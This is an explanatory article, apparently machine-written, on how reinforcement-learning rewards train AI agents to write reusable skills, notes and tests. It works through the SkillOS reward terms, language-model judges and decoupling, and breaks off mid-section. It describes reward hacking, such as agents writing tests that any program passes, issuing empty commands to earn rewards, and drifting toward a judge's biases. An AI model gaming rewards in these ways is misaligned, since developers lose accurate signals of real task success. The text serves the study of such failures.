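# Rewarding the skills, notes and tests that AI agents write for their own later use, and how such rewards go wrong

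## Agents that write for their own later use, and how they are rewarded

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reading the results. By default, what it works out during one task is lost with the transcript before the next. Developers have therefore built agents that write things down for later use, such as instructions for a kind of task, notes on past events, plans, small programs, and tests for their own code. These are artifacts, meaning texts or programs that an agent writes during one step or task and that it or another model uses in a later one.

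Some developers now also train models to write better artifacts. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The hard part is choosing the reward, because an artifact's value depends on whether it helps with later tasks, and those tasks have not happened when the agent writes it.

### From one household task to the next

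*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a text version of a simulated household that researchers still use to test such agents. The agent reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go to", "take" or "heat". The six types of task range from fetching an object to chores in which the agent must first heat, cool or clean it.

Suppose an agent is told to clean a spatula and put it on the dining table. It opens drawers until it finds a spatula, washes it at the sink and carries it to the table. In the system described in *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a second model then reads the record of the run, a verdict on whether the run succeeded, and any related skills already on file. It can add, rewrite or delete a skill. A skill is an artifact describing how to carry out a kind of task, and in this system it is a short text file with a name, a description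 of when to use it, and instructions. A useful file from this run would leave out the spatula and record where to look for kitchen objects and that washing comes before placing.

The file goes into the skill bank, the collection of stored skills. When the next task arrives, such as putting a clean mug on a desk, a keyword search selects up to five skills from the bank, and the system pastes them into the prompt of the model that does the task. After that run, the second model edits the bank again.

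In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, an agent had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. Without skills, it searched irrelevant containers until it ran out of steps. With a retrieved skill containing the advice to examine objects near light sources, it picked up the CD, went to the lamp and finished the task. They chose the example to illustrate how a skill can help, so it doesn't show how often skills do.

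### Artifacts, writers and executors

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, distinguishes skills, which hold procedures, from ordinary memories, which hold observations and facts. A plan breaks one task into steps. The agent normally discards it at the end of the session, but it still counts as an artifact because the agent writes it at one step and follows it at later ones. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. A coding agent can write tests and then use them to choose between its own solutions or to repair those solutions.

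Even skills vary in form. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) uses files with four parts: a name, a one-line description of the task family, a numbered workflow, and notes on edge cases and known failures. It leaves out details specific to a single task. *Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two parts, a strategy and a description of the situations it suits. Other systems store skills as code that the agent can call.

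Every such system has a writer, the model that produces or edits the artifact, and an executor, the model that does the task with the artifact in its context. Papers also call the writer a curator, generator or manager. Shi and colleagues use one model in both roles. It searches the bank of skills, picks one, does the task and writes a new skill at the end, and training changes all these abilities together. Ouyang and colleagues train only the writer and keep the executor frozen, meaning its weights never change. *Write, Execute, Refine* also trains only the writer and freezes the executor, so the writer can affect a task only through the text that goes into the executor's prompt.

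If the executor is frozen, a rise in success during training suggests that the artifacts helped, because the executor itself cannot have become better at housework. When one model both writes and uses the skills, success can rise because the model has learned the tasks, even if the skills contribute little. A drawback of freezing the executor, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the writer can adapt to any mismatch between its skills and the executor's habits.

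### From prompted libraries to trained writers

The best-known early system, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), involved no training. It had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, play the building game Minecraft by writing small programs. When a program seemed to work, a second instance of GPT-4 checked whether it had achieved the task. If it had, *Voyager* stored the program in a library under a description of what it did. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 could use to build new ones.

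The library helped with some goals more than others. In a fresh world with unfamiliar goals, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three runs, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three runs and needed 36 rounds. The library made almost no difference for the simplest wooden and stone tools. Wang and colleagues also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT, a separate agent that had failed at all of the unfamiliar goals, and it then reached them in 4 of 12 runs. There were only three runs per goal, but the AutoGPT result suggests that the stored programs were useful apart from the agent that wrote them.

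Later results were worse for skills that models write on request. Jiang and colleagues report results from SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. A capable model does not reliably write something useful when told to. In 2025 researchers began to train models, some teaching a small model to use skills that a stronger model had written and others training the model that writes the skills. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares nineteen systems for creating skills and classifies four of them under reinforcement learning.

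### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching a model mathematics. The idea is to grade on a curve. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, each of which is one rollout. A reward function scores every attempt. The method then compares each score with the average of the group, and the difference, called the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces that attempt. For attempt *i* in a group of *G*, the original formula is

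$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. In the basic version every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt gets the same advantage. Training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can move the model.

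Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task, and each earns a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. If four succeed, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If only one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so that success has an advantage of about 2.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

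Many versions leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that it biases training by difficulty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that the division gives the largest advantages to problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves, although problems it solves about half the time carry more information. Ouyang and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing, while Shi and colleagues normalise within each group. The choice also affects the balance between rewards when developers add several together.

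A single attempt at writing skills can span many tasks. Ouyang and colleagues count a chain of ten related ALFWorld tasks as one rollout. Each chain starts with an empty skill bank, which the writer edits after every task, and eight such chains form a group. The comparison is fair only if the chains face the same conditions. *EASE* (2026), which trains one writer to serve several frozen executors, therefore keeps the executor and the order of tasks fixed within each group and varies the executor between groups.

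### Why task success alone teaches slowly

The natural reward is success at the task, as judged by an environment, a test or a reference answer. This is called the outcome reward, and it reaches the writer late. A skill written during the first task in a chain may help with the third or the ninth, or the search may never retrieve it. Ouyang and colleagues call the feedback "indirect and delayed". In their method, all the writer's edits in a chain share one advantage, so a useless skill in a successful chain gets the same reinforcement as a useful one in that chain. Working out which earlier decision deserves a later reward is called credit assignment.

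Shi and colleagues face a harder version of this problem because their model writes its skill at the end of a task, and the skill's later benefit isn't yet known when the reward has to be computed. They instead use the result of the task just finished, minus the success record of the best skill that the search retrieved for it. This reward is fixed before the model starts writing the new skill, so it rewards writing after a surprisingly good run, regardless of how good the new skill is.

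Outcome reward is also sparse. ALFWorld gives a reward only for completing the full instruction, as *Multi²* (2026) notes. An agent told to put a hot potato on the counter fails if it puts a cold one there. Shridhar and colleagues also report a partial-credit measure, but the usual reward does not include it. With all-or-nothing rewards, groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, in GRPO with groups of eight, an easy problem produced a usable update in about 5.3 steps per training run, compared with 2.1 for a problem in the hardest category. Averaging over a chain reduces this problem, because nine later tasks can give ten different scores.

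The softening takes a lot of computing time. To get eight numbers to compare, a group of eight chains with ten tasks each must run eighty household tasks of up to thirty actions. Ouyang and colleagues trained their ALFWorld writer for about three days on sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, although the writer and the executor used in training were both small models, with eight billion parameters each.

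Every result also depends on the ability of the executor, the model that uses the skill. *EvoGuard* (2026) defines a skill's utility as the expected outcome of a given executor working with that skill. A single run is therefore only one noisy sample of an average, and because that average depends on both the skill and the executor, the same file can help one model a lot and another little. Results from Ouyang and colleagues support this. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write skills for two executors without special training. On ALFWorld, a Gemini 2.5 Pro executor improved from 66.4% to 79.3%, while a much smaller executor, Qwen3-8B, improved from 47.9% to 50.7%, less than the spread between repeated runs. The two executors did not use identical skills, since each set was developed from its own executor's runs.

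An executor can also fail to use a good skill. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) placed the entire skill bank in the executor's context and found only a modest gain, evidently because the executor did not reliably use the right skill at the right moment. An executor can succeed without any skills, too, as Qwen3-8B did on nearly half of the ALFWorld tasks. A single success or failure after reading a skill is therefore weak evidence of whether the skill was good.

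### What a reward can measure, and how it can mislead

Developers respond by adding heuristic rewards, which are given for properties of the artifact, or of its use, that they expect to accompany later success. Some of these rewards measure only the text. For the skill of cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, a program can immediately check that the file is short and has the required parts, and a judge (a language model that scores the text against written criteria) can rate how clear and general it seems. Once another task arrives, a developer can also measure how the executor behaves with the skill, such as whether it follows the procedure or reaches the sink in fewer steps. But developers directly care only about the outcome, which is whether the mug ends up clean and on the desk. Measuring behavior is slower and more expensive than checking the text, and measuring the outcome is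 more so. Good scores for text and behavior don't guarantee success, because an executor can faithfully follow a well-written skill whose procedure is wrong.

The danger is that, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) draws on earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant to list four mechanisms behind the law. Two of them correspond to failures that are easy to confuse.

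One way such rewards go wrong is that the model exploits them. For example, a coding agent that earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests it wrote itself can write tests that any program would pass. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly in ways that do not serve the goal the reward stands for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation and safety, stresses that the term covers several mechanisms, including exploiting a learned judge, exploiting visible test cases and tampering with the environment in which the tests run. None of these mechanisms requires the model to intend harm.

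In the other case, the reward was a poor measure of quality from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers run long, but rewarding length then produces longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with skills if brief ones mostly came from easy tasks. Rewarding brevity would then lead the agent to write shorter skills without improving its results on later tasks.

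The visible symptom in that case is decoupling, meaning that the heuristic reward rises while task success stays flat or falls. Decoupling alone doesn't identify the cause, because reward hacking and a badly chosen reward can both produce it. Hacking can also occur without decoupling, since a model may cheat on a few tasks while its average success still improves.

Some definitions don't clearly separate reward hacks from honest mistakes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts an output as a hack when it scores above one threshold on the training reward and below another on a better measure that isn't used in training. That rule is easy to apply, but it would also count an honest mistake that the training tests missed. To tell the two apart, someone has to look at how the output earned its score. *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers to state their rule for calling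 something an exploit, and to report whether the behaviour persists once they close the loophole.

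## Rewards for valid format and short length

The simplest heuristic rewards check the format and length of what the writer produces. Ouyang and colleagues use both checks in SkillOS, the system from the household example, along with rewards for later success and for the judged quality of the text.

### Four rewards for one chain of tasks

In SkillOS, the ten ALFWorld tasks in a chain are all of one type, so a skill about cleaning can help with the next cleaning task. Mathematics problems have no type labels, so Gemini 2.5 Pro tags each one with its concepts, strategies and common pitfalls, and a program links problems that share tags but aren't near-duplicates. Each of these chains has five to twelve problems, mostly in order of increasing difficulty.

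Once the executor has worked through a chain, the writer receives the reward

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + 1.0\,r_{\text{call}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{content}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{comp}}$$

The task reward is the average success on every task except the first, which the executor attempts with an empty skill bank. The call reward concerns the commands with which the writer adds, updates or deletes skills. It is the fraction of commands that run without error, averaged over the chain. The content reward is a score from a judge, the larger model Qwen3-32B. The last term rewards compression:

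$$r_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|\chi_i|}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks, |*S*ᵢ| is the length of the whole bank after the writer's *i*-th turn, and |*χ*ᵢ| is the length of the writer's input on that turn, both in tokens. The input includes the record of the latest run and the retrieved skills. Ouyang and colleagues added this term to discourage the writer from copying the record into the bank.

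In a chain of ten tasks, one extra success adds about 0.11 to the reward, and a turn in which every command fails lowers it by 0.10. Shrinking the bank from the length of the input to nothing adds only 0.05.

### Who decides that a task succeeded

The first term rewards successful runs, but during training a model judges which runs succeeded. According to Ouyang and colleagues, that model is the frozen executor, which reads the record of its own run. Its instructions for ALFWorld are to ignore the agent's claims, credit only what the simulator's replies confirm, and count an ambiguous run as a failure.

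The instructions for WebShop, a simulated online shop, are much looser. The judge averages four scores, for product type, requested attributes, price and completion of the purchase, and counts the run as a success if the average is at least 0.5. An agent that buys the right type of product, but with none of the requested attributes and at too high a price, scores exactly 0.5 and passes. The benchmark itself counts a purchase as a success only if everything matches.

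A writer could therefore earn more in training by producing skills that lead to nearly correct purchases, or to runs that look complete but aren't. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how often the verdicts agree with the benchmarks. Their test results don't have this problem, because the benchmarks' own rules decide success during testing. *EASE* uses the same four kinds of reward with the same weights, but takes its training verdicts from ALFWorld itself.

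### Valid commands that do nothing

The call reward exists because a malformed command leaves the bank unchanged, so a writer that cannot issue valid commands gets no useful feedback on its skills. In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to keep notes on long texts and conversations. One small model, Qwen3-8B, kept writing "semantic_memory" where the command accepted only "semantic". Even after they changed the command to accept the longer name, Qwen3-8B earned lower rewards than the smaller Qwen3-4B, so the format was only part of the problem.

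The reward measures whether commands run, regardless of what they accomplish. In SkillOS, an update command requires only the name of an existing skill. If the writer supplies no new text, the skill doesn't change, but the command still counts as valid under the stated definition. The writer can also reduce its risk of errors by issuing fewer commands, since one valid command out of one scores as well as five out of five. It could also save a placeholder such as "Here we save the summary" without including a summary. A syntax check would accept such entries, but Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to reject them.

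Neither paper reports a trained writer that settled into writing empty commands. One reason may be that the call reward stops mattering once the writer has learned the syntax. If all eight chains in a group contain only valid commands, each receives a call reward of 1.0, which cancels out when GRPO compares them.

*SkillMentor* (2026) also accepts only valid skills into its bank, and requires a measured improvement above 0.5 when the executor tries the task again. Its reward for a new skill gives a weight of 0.3 to valid format and 0.7 to that improvement. A valid but useless skill therefore still earns 0.3 in training, but it doesn't reach later tasks.

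### Short banks and long inputs

An empty bank gets the highest possible compression score. Suppose the writer's input is 3,000 tokens long throughout a chain and the bank is 600 tokens, or 20% of that. Emptying the bank raises the compression score from 0.8 to 1, which at a weight of 0.05 adds 0.01 to the reward. One percentage point of task success adds the same amount. The writer therefore gains by emptying the bank if its skills together raise success by less than one percentage point.

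That is a modest distortion, and dropping useless skills is sensible. But a skill's benefit is much harder to measure than its length. If the executor succeeds on about half of its tasks and the results are independent, chance alone typically moves the average over nine tasks by about 17 percentage points, while the length of the bank is known exactly. This noise averages out over many chains, but early in training, when the writer's skills rarely help, the compression reward consistently pushes the writer to write less.

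The reward also penalizes early skills the most, although they have the most chances to help. Because the score averages over the whole chain, a skill written after the first of ten tasks counts against the writer ten times, while one written after the last task counts once.

The compression reward was too weak to keep skills short. Ouyang and colleagues found that, early in training, the writer added generic sections of tips, recommendations and additional guidance, which made skills wordier without making them much more useful. With a 3,000-token input, adding a 100-token section lowers the reward by less than 0.002. Later in training, the additions shifted towards instructions for handling failures and conditions for departing from the usual workflow. The compression reward cannot explain that shift, because 100 tokens lower it by the same amount whether they contain useful instructions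 or vague advice.

The writer could also score higher if its input became longer. If the executor takes extra steps and the input doubles to 6,000 tokens, the same 600-token bank falls from 20% of the input to 10%, and the reward rises by 0.005. The writer does not control the executor but can influence it through skills. For example, an instruction to search every drawer would lengthen the record. There is no sign that this happened in SkillOS, where ALFWorld runs averaged 21.1 steps without skills and 18.9 with the trained writer.

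*EASE* had to close a related loophole, because it adds about 250 tokens to the writer's input to describe the current executor and its recent behavior. Under the original formula, this description would have made every bank look smaller. In the example above, the 600-token bank would count as only 18.5% of a 3,250-token input. *EASE* therefore leaves the description out when it calculates the input's length. The fix is narrow, as *EASE* acknowledges, because longer runs and longer retrieved skills can still change the denominator. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the length of the finished notes by the length of the source text, which the writer can't change.

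### When brevity gets a larger weight

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence of what a stronger compression reward does. Their model reads a long text in chunks and keeps a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. A frozen Qwen3-32B then answers questions using entries retrieved from these notes. The reward closely resembles the one in the later SkillOS. Accuracy on the questions and valid commands each have a weight of 1, and compression has a weight of 0.05. The weight for judged content was evidently 0.1. The paper gives it as 1 in one place and 0.1 in another, but the results listed for 0.1 are identical to the main results.

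They also trained models with other compression weights. The table shows the averages over seven validation datasets and the results for one of them, NLU, in which the model must learn 68 categories of user request from labelled examples.

| Compression weight | Average length of notes (tokens) | Average score | Length on NLU (tokens) | Score on NLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 0.630 | 5,400 | 0.629 |
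| 0.05 | 7,900 | 0.642 | 6,500 | 0.658 |
| 0.2 | 4,700 | 0.525 | 800 | 0.176 |
| 0.4 | 3,600 | 0.509 | 1,400 | 0.405 |

At a weight of 0.2, the model stored almost none of the labelled examples on NLU, and accuracy fell sharply. The effect was even larger on BANKING77, a test with 77 categories of bank customers' questions, where the notes shrank from 133,000 tokens to 5,000 and accuracy fell from 70% to 2%. The compression score rose while success at the task fell, which is an example of decoupling.

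The damage depended on the task. On a test with only six question categories, the notes shrank from 120,000 tokens to 3,000 and accuracy rose from 71% to 81%. A few general rules may be enough to separate six categories, but not 77. Accuracy on BANKING77 also did not fall steadily as the weight increased, and was back up to 38% at a weight of 0.4. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for these settings, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

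On NLU, the model lost more reward through lower accuracy than it gained by shortening its notes, which suggests that it did not give up accuracy for a higher reward. The source texts there are about 6,100 tokens long, so cutting the notes from 6,500 tokens to 800 raised the compression score by about 0.94. At a weight of 0.2, that added 0.19 to the reward, while accuracy fell by 0.48. One possible reason training led to a strategy that was worse on these two terms combined is that shorter notes always raise the compression score, while better notes raise accuracy only if the search finds them and the answering model uses them.

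The compression reward, weighted at 0.05 as in SkillOS, had little effect on average length. The clearest saving was in summarising book chapters, where the notes shrank from 4,500 to 2,200 tokens with almost no change in score. The low weight seems safe mainly because it has so little effect. Removing the judged-content reward did more harm, lowering the average score from 0.642 to 0.543.

### What the rewards contributed in SkillOS

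With Qwen3-8B as the executor, Ouyang and colleagues report 47.9% success on ALFWorld without skills, 53.1% with skills from an untrained Qwen3-8B writer, and 61.2% after they trained that writer. The trained writer also beat the untrained one by 8.8 and 9.5 points with two executors it was not trained with. On WebShop, training raised success from 13.6% to 16.5%, and repeated runs varied by less than a point. These results support the method as a whole.

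The evidence for the separate rewards is much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues retrained the writer with one component removed at a time and tested it on ALFWorld:

| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.2% | 18.9 |
| Without the content reward | 58.6% | 20.1 |
| Without the compression reward | 60.0% | 19.3 |
| With random instead of related tasks | 57.3% | 20.6 |

The full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs, larger than any gap in the table. Even the three-run average is uncertain by about 2.7 points. Removing the compression reward lowered the success rate by 1.2 points, or fewer than two of the 140 test tasks. Every removal reduced success and increased the number of steps, which mildly supports the full design, but the experiment can't establish that rewarding compression helps.

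Ouyang and colleagues did not test a version without the call reward, although they weight it ten times as heavily as the content reward and twenty times as heavily as the compression reward. They also credit the compression reward with a slight rise in deletions during training, but they don't show how often the writer deleted skills without that reward, so the rise may have had another cause.

### The same skill for different executors

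Format and length rewards also don't depend on which model will use the skill. With Qwen3-8B as the executor, Gemini 2.5 Pro's skills did no better than those of the untrained Qwen3-8B writer (50.7% against 53.1% success, a gap within the noise) and much worse than those of the trained Qwen3-8B writer. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a frontier model's skills may not suit a small executor's abilities or habits. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the executor, the success rate was 80.2% using the trained Qwen3-8B writer's skills, close to the rate using Gemini's own.

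*EASE* tested this more directly by training a separate SkillOS writer for each of three executors and then swapping them. Each writer did best with the executor it had trained with. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B reached 50.0% with its own writer but 41.1% with one trained for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Even an untrained writer did better, at 43.2%. (*EASE* uses a different set of test tasks and gives each task type equal weight, so these figures are not comparable with those above.)

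*EASE* addresses this with a single writer that is given the description of the executor. A program compiles most of this description from up to 16 recent tasks, including details such as how often the environment rejected the executor's actions and how quickly the executor recovered. This writer beat the separately trained ones on ALFWorld by 3.4 to 5.0 points. The advantage is not large, since reordering the tasks changed the writer's success with Qwen3-8B by up to 3.3 points. Removing the description reduced success by 7.5 to 9.5 points.

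*EASE* also reinforces only edits that meet two conditions. First, a later search must either retrieve the edited skill or be one that would have retrieved the unedited version. Second, on at least one task with such a search, the executor's actions must differ from those in its earlier runs without skills by more than those runs differ from one another. An update that changes nothing doesn't meet both conditions, so the writer no longer learns to make empty updates to earn the call reward.

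A turn containing only malformed commands also changes nothing, so training ignores it too and does not directly discourage the mistake. *EASE* accepts this drawback and reports that dropping both tests lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Ignoring the same share of edits at random worked no better than using all of them.

The *EASE* writer also kept smaller banks. With the Qwen3-8B executor on ALFWorld, its banks held 35 skills on average, compared with 60 for the SkillOS writer and 85 for an untrained writer. The *EASE* and SkillOS writers were trained with the same weight on compression, so the drop from 60 to 35 must have come mainly from the other changes in *EASE*.

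### Limiting the bank without paying for brevity

A developer can also simply set a limit. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) allows a fixed number of skills and records of mistakes in its bank for each family of tasks. When the bank is full, the system uses scores based on the runs behind each skill to help decide what to keep. An empty bank gets no extra reward under this rule, and a longer input doesn't raise the limit. But the limit applies to the number of entries, so a writer could still make each entry longer.

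*SkillBrew* (2026) instead penalises banks that fill up with skills the search rarely retrieves. This targets clutter more directly than counting tokens, because a long skill that many tasks need is not clutter. It also requires observing later tasks, so a developer can no longer calculate the score from the text alone.

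## Rewards from a language model that judges quality

Format and length checks don't measure whether a skill's advice makes sense, so developers use a language model as a judge and give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. In SkillOS, the judge's score has a weight of only 0.1 in the reward. Other systems give the judge more influence.

### How a judge scores a skill

In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer exam-style questions in fields such as law, management and mathematics. When it lacks the knowledge a question requires, the model can search the web and turn what it finds into a skill. Each skill has a name, a description of when to use it, a workflow and code. For later questions, a search retrieves up to three skills from the bank of saved skills. The same model writes and uses the skills.

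A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, rates each new skill for grounding, which means how far the web pages support the skill's claims. This judge is instructed to pick out the most important claims, such as formulas, constants and procedures, and decide whether each is supported by the pages, comes from the writer's prior knowledge, or is fabricated. For each supported claim, it must quote a short passage as proof. It then scores the whole skill from 1 to 10, and a program converts the score to a number between 0 and 1.

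Qwen3.7-Max also rates the web searches. It gives one score from 0 to 3 for looking for general methods rather than the answer to the specific question, and another for finding useful evidence. Each score of 0 or 1 adds 0.15 to a penalty. The quality of a run is

$$q = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{reuse}} + s_{\text{ground}}}{2} - p\right)$$

where *s*<sub>ground</sub> is the grounding score and *p* is the penalty for poor searches. The reuse score, *s*<sub>reuse</sub>, doesn't come from a judge. It depends on how well a frozen model answers three similar questions with the skill and without it.

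The final reward gives a weight of 0.7 to the task, mainly for a correct answer, and up to 0.3 to quality. A run that searched the web receives the quality part only if, within its group of 16 runs, the accuracy of runs that searched was over 25 percentage points higher than that of runs that answered directly. For a run that receives the quality part, raising the grounding score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.075 to the reward, compared with about 0.7 for a correct answer.

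Training uses only the judge's score, not its reasons. If two runs find the same pages and both reach the correct answer, the run whose skill stays closer to those pages will tend to score higher. The writer may learn to work more carefully from its sources. It may also learn to leave out correct knowledge that the pages don't mention, because the rubric gives low marks to skills that rely on prior knowledge.

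With Qwen3-8B, the trained system answered 60.7% of questions correctly. The original model, without searches or skills, scored 51.4%, and a model that Ye and colleagues trained to search but not to write skills scored 57.7%. Removing the grounding and reuse scores together lowered the system's accuracy to 57.6%, but that comparison can't isolate the judge's contribution. Removing the penalty for poor searches, which depends entirely on the judge, lowered accuracy to 58.9%, which is some evidence that judged rewards can help, although in this case the judge was assessing searches rather than skills.

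Ye and colleagues also report that training reduced the average rate of five kinds of failure, including skills that distort the evidence, from 25.3% to 11.9%. But Qwen3.7-Max, which supplied the judged rewards in training, also identified those failures. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they are based on an answer key.

### Agreement between judges and experts

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LAZYMEM*, checked their judge against human experts. Their system stores conversations word for word and writes notes only when a question arrives. A model with four billion parameters drops the retrieved messages that seem irrelevant and shortens the rest. A frozen Qwen3-32B then answers the question from these notes.

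Qwen3-32B also serves as the judge during training. It scores each note from 0 to 2 for faithfulness, which is whether the original message supports the note, and from 0 to 2 for utility, which is how much the note helps with the question. The judge sees the original message, the question, the correct answer and the reasoning that leads to it. If *f* is the faithfulness score and *u* is the utility score, the note receives

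$$Q = \begin{cases} (f+u)/4 & \text{if } f > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } f = 0 \end{cases}$$

A fabricated note scores 0, even if it looks helpful. A faithful but irrelevant note scores 0.5, so a second reward measures, using labels in the dataset, whether the model kept the right messages. Each of these rewards has a weight of 0.5 in the main phase of training.

To test the judge, Yu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 notes from training. Three experts scored them with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched the experts' combined verdict on 91 notes for faithfulness and 85 for utility.

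This suggests that the judge applies the rubric much as experts do. It doesn't show that high-scoring notes lead to correct answers, because the experts, like the judge, only read the notes. A single sample also can't show whether the judge and the experts agreed less as the writer adapted to the judge.

On 100 test questions, reviewers attributed 15 errors to some stage of the system, and traced 13 of those to notes that had lost or distorted information. In one case, the notes included the $350,000 loan pre-approval but not the $325,000 sale price, so the answering model could not calculate the difference. A judge that scores notes one at a time will miss such omissions because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a note can be faithful and useful on its own while omitting a detail that matters only in combination with other notes.

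Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 73% to 85%. The model trained on the judged reward and the label-based reward together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the judged reward.

### Why a convincing skill may not help

Yu and colleagues' judge has the question and its answer. Judging a skill is harder, because the judge must predict from the text how an executor will behave on many different tasks. It can be wrong even when the writer has not learned to exploit it. It may approve clear advice that repeats what the executor already does, or a sensible rule that a small executor applies at the wrong moment. In Ye and colleagues' system, a skill that accurately copies a mistake from a web page can get full marks for grounding.

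Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills from strong models help in *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization*. They used ALFWorld and WebShop, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an executor that was still in training. The executor made several attempts at a task. GPT-5.4 then read the failures and wrote a skill, and the executor made the same number of new attempts at that task with the skill added. The skill's marginal utility is the average reward with the skill minus the average reward without it. For example, if three of eight attempts succeeded without the skill and five of eight with it, its marginal utility would be 0.25.

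On both benchmarks, the average marginal utility stayed close to zero throughout training. Every five training steps, Zhang and colleagues compared the skills that had positive utility and ranked in the top 20% with all the others and found a clear gap. They conclude that a few skills helped, while many were useless or harmful. Skills from Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern.

The near-zero average is the more reliable finding, since it appeared even though the test favored the skills. GPT-5.4 wrote each skill after seeing failures on the same task that Zhang and colleagues used to measure it. The division into good and bad skills is less certain. If the executor succeeds about half the time, chance alone typically changes the difference between two groups of eight attempts by 25 percentage points. Some skills will therefore reach the top 20% by luck, and sorting skills by measured utility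 would produce a gap even if they were all equally good.

Some evidence suggests that part of the difference is real. Zhang and colleagues built a system that keeps only skills that do well on this test. When the system stored new skills without testing them, its success rate fell from 92.2% to 90.6% on ALFWorld and from 78.1% to 75.0% on WebShop. These drops are small but in the expected direction.

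The study doesn't report a judge's scores for these skills, so we can't tell from it how often a judge would approve of a useless one. But GPT-5.4, a capable model, had read the failed attempts and was trying to write something helpful. A judge of similar ability that read only the finished skill would have less information about whether it works.

### What happens when a model trains against a judge

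A judge's errors become more serious once a model trains on its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the real quality of the output, *B* is the judge's bias and *ε* is random noise. The bias might favor long answers, for instance, or answers that flatter the user. Random noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but bias does not. If a confident tone reliably adds a little to the score, training will make that tone more common. A model that writes skills could drift in the same way towards longer instructions or phrases that echo the rubric, even if neither helps the executor.

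*OPD Before RL* (2026) documents a bias toward answers that claim to be correct. A keyword search flagged 3,082 answers from its training runs for such claims, and their average score was 0.83. The scores fell when a judge regraded the answers and had to quote the text that satisfied each criterion.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton described how a model trained against a learned reward usually improves at first by a separate measure of quality, then peaks and declines. Experiments in 2026 produced the same pattern with judges and rubrics, but they tested answers to medical and scientific questions, not skills. The judge's score was also the main or only reward in those experiments, whereas grounding contributes at most 0.15 to the reward in Ye and colleagues' system. Judged skills may therefore deteriorate more slowly, but the experiments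 show what can happen when the judge's score dominates the reward.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 test questions, using rubrics written by physicians. Both scores rose at first, but after about 240 steps the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% after 600 steps.

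Strictness alone would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores fell while the other judge's scores rose, because a stricter grader would give lower scores throughout. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge might make new errors as the answers change, so they also read the answers and found that the model had settled into template-like responses.

### Stronger judges and incomplete rubrics

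The obvious solution is to train with a better judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

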